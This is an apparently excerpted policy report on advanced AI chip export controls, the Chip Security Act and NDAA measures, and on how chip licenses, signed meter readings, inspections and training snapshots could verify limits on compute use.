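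Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, gave MIT Technology Review a different account of Nvidia's view. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the interview, *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), he said that when technical safeguards came up, Nvidia's reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". He added that the company never put anything in writing.

One legislator's memory of private conversations is weak evidence by itself, but the account became much more believable when Nvidia decided to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers less than three weeks after the interview appeared. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, cites Bloomberg's description of the decision as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls.

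Nvidia had also questioned whether tracking was necessary. In October, when MIT Technology Review asked whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent smuggling, the company replied that governments and the media had found "insignificant diversion" compared with the computing power China already has. The smuggling estimate that Tavenner cites suggests that diversion is significant, at least for frontier training. Tavenner describes 450,000 chips as equivalent in computing power to one or two leading AI supercomputers as of early 2026. That could be a small share of a country's computing power and still be enough to train a very capable model.

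None of this shows whether licensing is feasible, because software that reports a chip's location to a willing customer is much easier to build than a lock that has to resist tampering by the chip's owner. The industry's objection looks weak against location checks but would be considerably stronger against a law requiring expiring licenses on chips already in use.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

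The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026, by a vote of 42 to 0 according to The Lobby News' bill tracker, *Chip Security Act* (2025). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification" of whether somebody has illegally diverted the chip.

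The definition of a mechanism covers security features in software, firmware or hardware, as well as physical measures such as periodic audits at the customer's site. The Commerce Department could therefore accept inspections for some chips and require ping-based checks for others. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" doesn't mean random, and an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can prepare for them.

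The Commerce Department would also have to write a rule for cases where a mechanism can't confirm that a chip is where it should be. The rule would require someone to inform BIS after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. Since the stated consequence is a report, the chip would fail open, meaning it would keep working.

Commerce would then assess whether to add "enhanced" mechanisms and could require any it judged appropriate. The table shows the latest date for each step if the March version became law in December 2026.

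| Step | Deadline in the March 2026 version | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Basic mechanisms on exported chips | 1 year after enactment | December 2027 |
| Rule on reporting failed checks | 1 year after enactment | December 2027 |
| Assessment of enhanced mechanisms | 2 years after enactment | December 2028 |
| Enhanced mechanisms on exported chips (optional) | 2 years after the assessment | December 2030 |

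The original bill of May 2025 set shorter deadlines, with 180 days for each of the first two steps and one year for the assessment. It also said the Secretary "shall" require suitable enhanced mechanisms, which the March version changed to "may". Rehman suspects industry pressure and urges Commerce to act well before the deadlines.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) does not count a new condition on export licenses as a federal mandate for companies that already need those licenses, because they have no presumption of approval. Companies that make, sell or transfer advanced AI chips but need no export license would face a new mandate.

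### Whether the bill allows expiring licenses

The March provisions do not require expiring licenses. An inspection program could satisfy the basic duty without any change to the chip. An expiring license alone probably could not satisfy that duty, because it limits how long a chip runs but does not show where the chip is.

The bill's wording doesn't appear to exclude licenses either. A license check is a firmware or hardware security mechanism in the ordinary sense, and Commerce could argue that a location test at each renewal provides the verification described in the bill. A manufacturer could reply that the power to require verification doesn't extend to requiring a shutdown.

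The provision on enhanced mechanisms is a more natural route to licensing. In the May 2025 text published by the House China Select Committee, the assessment had to cover possible mechanisms "to prevent, hinder, and detect the unauthorized use" of chips, and preventing unauthorised use is the purpose of a chip license. If the final law keeps that purpose, Commerce would have a decent basis for considering licenses, though under the March version it could decline to require them and would have until 2030 to decide.

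An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would let the required mechanisms vary by region and company, according to the risk of diversion. This would suit licensing, since CNAS proposed starting with chips bound for high-risk places. The amendment also ties the basic duty to a set of recommendations, so the deadlines and the duty itself could still change in the final bill.

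The March version of the bill lets Commerce keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman wants to make the record compulsory. Whatever the bill means for licensing, a license issuer would need a similar record to know which chips it should be licensing, and the inspectors in the earlier example would need one to trace chips that never updated.

### The annual defense bill

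Supporters are trying to pass the Chip Security Act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets US defense policy. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so it often includes measures that might not pass alone. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July on the move to add three export-control measures. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

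Support grew in November amid reports of Nvidia chips reaching China. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) quoted House Speaker Mike Johnson on a growing consensus for limits. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cites Politico. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures in the defense bill, and Bloomberg reported that the leaders could release the combined text within days. Congress had not passed the bill as of December 4.

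The other two measures would restrict sales directly. The MATCH Act covers chipmaking equipment. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block export licenses for other advanced chips.

The AI Overwatch Act could weaken the commercial case for chip licensing. Petrie suggested that Nvidia might adopt licensing voluntarily to reach markets that export controls had closed. If the ban applies to licensed and unlicensed chips alike, Nvidia can't gain access to China by adding licenses, at least while the ban lasts. This could remove a large incentive. Faisal reports that Nvidia made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China last quarter, even though it has told investors to expect no revenue there. Easier terms could still attract buyers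 in countries outside the ban.

The Commerce Department has also acted without waiting for Congress, releasing an interim final rule in November. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the controversy around Nvidia. Nvidia says it is applying the department's new remote access rules worldwide. These rules cover companies that use advanced chips over the internet from another country. A chip license can't easily control such use, because the chip stays where the issuer expects it to be while the customer is somewhere else.

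### Foster's plans for a license to operate

Foster has wanted to go beyond tracking from the start. Reuters reported in May 2025 that he planned a bill directing regulators to write rules for tracking chips and for preventing them from starting up without the proper export license. The Chip Security Act's basic requirement covers only tracking. The stricter bill that Foster plans for 2027 would require a license check before a chip could connect.

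These descriptions would produce different controls, depending on when the chip checks its license.

| When the chip checks | What an unlicensed owner could still do |
|---|---|
| At start-up | Keep a running chip on until it next restarts |
| When it connects to a network | Use the chip in isolation, or within a private cluster if the rule covers only outside connections |
| Throughout its operation, against an allowance or end date | Use what remains of the current license and any in reserve |

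A start-up check would be the simplest to add, because secure boot already checks firmware in a similar way. It would do little against an owner who obtained one valid license and then kept the chip running, although crashes and maintenance would eventually force a restart. A check at connection would work better for cloud companies, which can't serve customers offline, than for a secret training site. Foster's bill would create the deadman's switch that Petrie proposed only if it required licenses that expire and chips that enforce the expiry while running.

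## Judging what a lapsed license proves about past use

A licensing scheme produces records as a by-product. The issuer knows which licenses it signed, chips can report which ones they have used, and an inspector may find a chip that has stopped because it has no valid license. If a company or country has promised not to train a model above a certain size, these records could help show whether it kept the promise, but they are weaker evidence than they seem.

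### What attestation at launch leaves out

When a chip starts up, it can sign a report of the firmware it has loaded. On the H100, hardware blocks firmware changes until the next reset, so the report stays accurate until then. The report doesn't show which programs the chip runs afterwards, how long it runs them, or how many other chips are working on the same job.

Petrie and Aarne describe a fuller version, which the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were developing in 2025. Security keys in the server's main processor and the AI chip sign a record of the software present at the start and a temporary session key. The session key then signs any code or data that arrives later for training. A developer who hands over complete logs can show an auditor that a particular job ran as claimed. But the developer can also run other jobs outside this system, and those jobs won't appear in the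 signed logs.

A metered license contains no information about any particular job, but it covers everything the chip does. If the meter counted correctly and the chip halted at zero, the chip can't have done more work between two dates than its licenses allowed. Attestation at launch is still useful because the meter and the halt both depend on firmware in Petrie's 2024 design, so an inspector needs evidence after every restart that the chip loaded the right version.

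### A license issued

A signed license proves that the issuer allowed a chip to run, but not that the chip did any work. The owner may never have loaded the license, or may have switched the chip off an hour after starting it and forfeited the rest. An issuance record therefore gives only an upper limit on the chip's work, and the chip may have done none.

The ceiling is reliable only if the record includes all licenses from every body whose signature the chip accepts, plus any unused licenses the chip already held when the period began. Someone who stole a copy of the signing key could create licenses that appear in nobody's records.

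Petrie and colleagues point out that it is harder to prove that nobody has issued a license, as other states would want if a government reported chips missing. An issuance list with no entry for a chip isn't enough, since whoever keeps the list could leave entries out. One could keep the signing key in a device that numbers every signature it makes, so that a missing entry leaves a gap in the numbering.

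In the fresh-request design, licenses don't specify a chip, so the issuer may know how many licenses an owner received but not which chips used them.

### A signed report of use

A chip with stored licenses can sign a report giving the number of the last license it started. A chip that has started 12 licenses may have done less than 12 licenses' worth of work, because in Petrie's design a restart abandons whatever is left of the current license. For example, a chip that restarts every day starts seven licenses a week but does at most one week's work.

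The report does help lower the upper limit on the chip's past use, because it shows which licenses the chip has not started. If the issuer sent four licenses and the chip has started only two, it has done no computing under the other two.

A signed meter reading is better evidence than a lapsed license because it shows how many cycles passed. O'Gara and colleagues suggest having a protected part of the chip collect the measurements before the chip signs them. The inspector should also send a new random number for the chip to sign with the reading, so that no one can pass off an old reading, which would understate the work, as current.

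Even a perfect cycle count doesn't show whether the chip was working or waiting for data, or what it was computing. A count of operations would exclude time spent waiting but still wouldn't identify the job.

### A missed renewal

If a chip's renewal date passes with no request, the issuer cannot tell why from the missing request alone. The chip may be idle, broken, stolen or disconnected. It may still have licenses in reserve, or somebody may have tampered with it so that it no longer needs a license.

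Missed renewals will usually have innocent causes. Suppose that 1% of a site's 10,000 chips are out of service for innocent reasons when their renewals fall due, and that thieves have taken another ten. The issuer sees 110 missed renewals, of which only about 9% involve theft. Forty chips that miss renewal together after a reported cooling failure are less worrying than forty that do so without explanation, but in either case the owner has to produce the chips to prove it still has them.

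A missed renewal is therefore a reason to ask questions. If the owner then refuses to answer, the refusal is much stronger evidence than the missed renewal. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) makes the same point by comparison with financial audits, where refusing to cooperate is itself a sign of guilt.

Shavit designs for an owner who will break a rule only if it can still appear compliant. Missed renewals are unlikely to expose such an owner. If it had disabled the license check on some of its chips, it would have good reason to keep requesting licenses for them, so renewing on time isn't evidence of honesty either.

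### A chip found lapsed

If an inspector picks a chip and gives it a job, and the job doesn't run because the chip has no license, then the license check and the halt are working that day. The inspector could then test the meter by loading a very small license and timing how long the chip runs. Neither test shows that these parts worked last month, so the inspector also has to look for signs of tampering.

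Without a trustworthy clock, a lapsed chip looks the same whether it lapsed yesterday or a year ago. In the fresh-request design, every chip loses its allowance when the power goes off, so a chip that ran all month before being unplugged looks the same as one that never ran.

A chip that counts its used licenses in fuses offers better evidence. The count only goes up, so a reading of 12 means the chip has started at most 12 licenses in its life. If each license granted 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, an H100 can't have performed more than about 6.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP at 16-bit precision since licensing began. The inspector can also compare the reading with the issuer's records to look for forged licenses.

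### An inspector's example

If each of a site's 10,000 H100s received four of Petrie's sample licenses of 10<sup>15</sup> cycles over the past 27 days, and had none left over from before, the site had 40,000 licenses to use in that time. Each license covers at most 5.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP in 16-bit numbers, so together they cover at most 2.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or 4.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> in 8-bit.

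The inspector can also calculate a ceiling without looking at the licenses by multiplying the number of chips by their advertised peak speed and the length of the period. This gives slightly higher figures.

| Basis for the ceiling | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 27 days at peak speed, ignoring licenses | 2.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 4.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
| Four licenses per chip | 2.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 4.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
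| One license per chip | 5.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |

All of these figures are well below 10<sup>26</sup>, so the site can't have done a run of that size on these chips in those 27 days. This would be true even if the owner had disabled every meter, because it follows from the number of chips and their speed. The licenses add very little to this conclusion, because four of them last an H100 about 25 days at full clock speed, nearly the whole period.

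Licenses become informative when the issuer grants less compute than the chips could use. With one license per chip, the ceiling on 16-bit compute falls to about half of the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which a count of chips and days could not show. This conclusion depends entirely on the meters and halts working. It also depends on the number format, because the 8-bit ceiling is just above the threshold, although a run would have to reach 92% of the chips' theoretical maximum to meet the threshold.

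With four licenses per chip, the inspector can't tell whether a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations took place. Such a run would have needed 46% of the operations the licenses allowed if it used 16-bit numbers, or 23% if it used 8-bit numbers, and neither share is unusual for a training run. The chips might instead have spent the month answering users' questions with a finished model, or doing nothing. The records also don't show whether the chips contributed to a larger run that used other sites or other months.

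### Why the ceiling has to use peak speed

Real training runs fall well short of peak speed, but an inspector who assumes a typical speed could wrongly rule out a 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP run. At 40% of peak, the four licenses would cover only 8.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 16-bit numbers, but a team that reached 50% could have performed 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

Like a cap on training, the ceiling has to allow for the most efficient owner possible. Shavit likewise assumes that training uses every operation a chip can perform. For the same reason, the inspector has to assume the owner used the chip's fastest number format, unless a trusted meter recorded which formats were used. The 40% figure is still useful as an estimate, for instance when deciding which of several sites to visit first.

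The drawback is that even an honest owner can't account for the whole ceiling. Suppose the owner declares a single 16-bit run that kept all 10,000 chips busy the whole time at 40% of their peak speed. Subtracting its 8.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP from the ceiling leaves 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> unexplained. That would be enough for a second run, large enough to exceed the EU threshold, even though the chips had no time for one.

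### Signed readings and physical inspection

Signed readings of the operations each chip performed would remove most of this slack. If the readings at the example site added up to 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the inspector could rule out a 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP run there without assuming anything about efficiency. The H100's existing counters could supply these readings, but they would need protection against tampering, which Ansari still treats as a research problem.

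Add-on meters would be a partial substitute. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes tamper-detecting devices that could be added to existing hardware to sign readings of energy use and communication between chips. These could show that chips were busy and working together, but the board notes that they can't show what the chips were computing.

Physical inspection is much closer to being ready. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) finds no technological hurdles to periodic data center inspections but rates monitoring through special hardware as low in readiness. In Shavit's version, the inspector confirms a chip's serial number, reads its logs and checks for tampering. Owners who don't want inspectors in the building could send the selected chips to a neutral site.

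Inspectors can check a random sample of the chips. If somebody had tampered with 10% of the 10,000 chips, a sample of 22 would give a 90% chance of finding at least one tampered chip, assuming that tampering leaves visible traces. If somebody had tampered with only 1%, the same chance would require a sample of about 230. Inspection can confirm that the chips are present and their meters intact, which makes the ceiling more trustworthy. It doesn't lower the ceiling or show what work the chips did, unless they kept some record of it.

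### Saved training snapshots

Shavit proposes such a record. Firmware would pause the chip at random moments, about once every ten days in the paper's examples, and copy the model weights in its memory to the owner's storage. The firmware would also calculate a hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that practically no other data would match, and save it where the owner can't change it. The owner would keep a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the model at various stages.

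When an inspector finds a fingerprint on a chip, the owner must provide the matching weights and the transcript of the run that produced them. The inspector repeats a few segments and checks that the results are close to the saved copies. To protect trade secrets, these checks would run on a small group of isolated chips that both sides trust.

Large runs leave snapshots on many chips, so checking a small sample of chips can detect them. Suppose a rule bans runs above 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and the owner of the example site does a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Any snapshot from the second half of the run is evidence of a breach. Spreading that half over 27 days takes at least 2,100 chips, and about 2,000 of them will have saved a snapshot. Those 2,000 are a fifth of the site's chips, so by Shavit's formula a random sample of 11 chips has a better than 90% chance of including at least one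 of them.

Shavit also estimated the work for a worldwide scheme covering 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP run within 30 days of its end would take roughly 232,000 chip checks a year and 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

Proving that a transcript is genuine is much harder. Repeating an entire run would take as much compute as the original, and small hardware variations prevent two runs from matching exactly. According to Shavit, the tests available in 2023 relied on rules of thumb, and researchers had already found ways to fool the first one. Shavit left a secure and efficient test to future work.

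A chip can't easily distinguish training from other heavy computing, so Shavit would exempt some chips from the snapshot firmware. The guarantee would cover only the remaining chips. The proposal is only a design, and it still has open research problems.

### Accounting for all the computation

Compute accounting tries to explain a site's total compute use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the aim as matching enough of that total to declared jobs that no large undeclared job could fit in the remainder.

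Repeated calculations complicate the comparison. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of an operator who declares a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP when the chips performed 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, counting recalculated results. An inspector who didn't know about the recalculation would be unable to account for 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

Cautious assumptions can lead an inspector to overestimate how much an owner could be hiding. For example, the inspector might assume both that the whole site did useful computation at the best possible rate and that the declared jobs repeated no calculations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that these two assumptions are inconsistent for training.

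Accounting for chip-hours may be better. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* proposes repeating parts of declared jobs to check them. If the inspector also timed these repeats on similar chips, the owner in the earlier example could show that its one declared run filled all 27 days. The 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of apparent spare capacity would then be much less suspicious. This kind of accounting doesn't need new chips, and that report rates its feasibility as medium.

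FlexHEG would do the accounting in hardware, using its signed receipts. The guarantee processor could also certify that a chip was idle or offline, which would remove a major ambiguity in a license record. Petrie and colleagues suggest that an owner could combine the receipts into a single statement, such as that no run above a certain size took place on these chips, without revealing the jobs.

The receipts have to avoid counting the same work twice. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and passes the result to a second chip, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. A single running total could count the first chip's 2,000 operations twice and reach 5,000, when the chips performed only 3,000. Petrie and Aarne propose that each guarantee processor keep a separate count for every chip that contributed, and they calculate that a list covering a million chips would take up only about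 30 megabytes.

Receipts can also miss cases where a developer trains several networks separately and then uses them as parts of one larger system, because the hardware would have no simple way to detect this. Petrie and colleagues suggest that regulators could also require developers to report what each model is for.

No complete FlexHEG device exists yet, and experts disagree widely about whether one could work between rival states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates for this kind of verification hardware that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

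### Audit logs

Petrie's 2025 paper suggests, as future work, that security blocks could produce a tamper-resistant audit log, with each block attesting to the computations it had allowed. Thousands of separate entries should be harder to falsify than one meter reading.

The paper gives no design for the log, and the idea conflicts with two features of the main security block. The block stores no secrets, but it would need a secret key to sign entries. It also loses its allowance when the power goes off, so the entries would have to leave the chip or go into permanent memory before then. Because each block handles only one small function, someone would still have to show that a record of additions and redirected data packets reveals anything useful about the job.

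Petrie and Aarne consider a more conventional log, which describes each of the short programs sent to a chip. They estimate about ten programs a second, at a kilobyte each. For 10,000 chips over 27 days, that comes to roughly 230 terabytes (23 gigabytes per chip), which a large data center could easily store. The owner could keep its logs on site, like an aircraft's black box, and release them only after an incident or once the trade secrets in them were out of date.

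Ordinary software can already record this information, but inspectors could rely on the records only if the hardware prevented the owner from leaving entries out. Petrie and Aarne also warn that manual audits could take skilled engineers a long time, particularly if a developer had designed a job to hide a breach.
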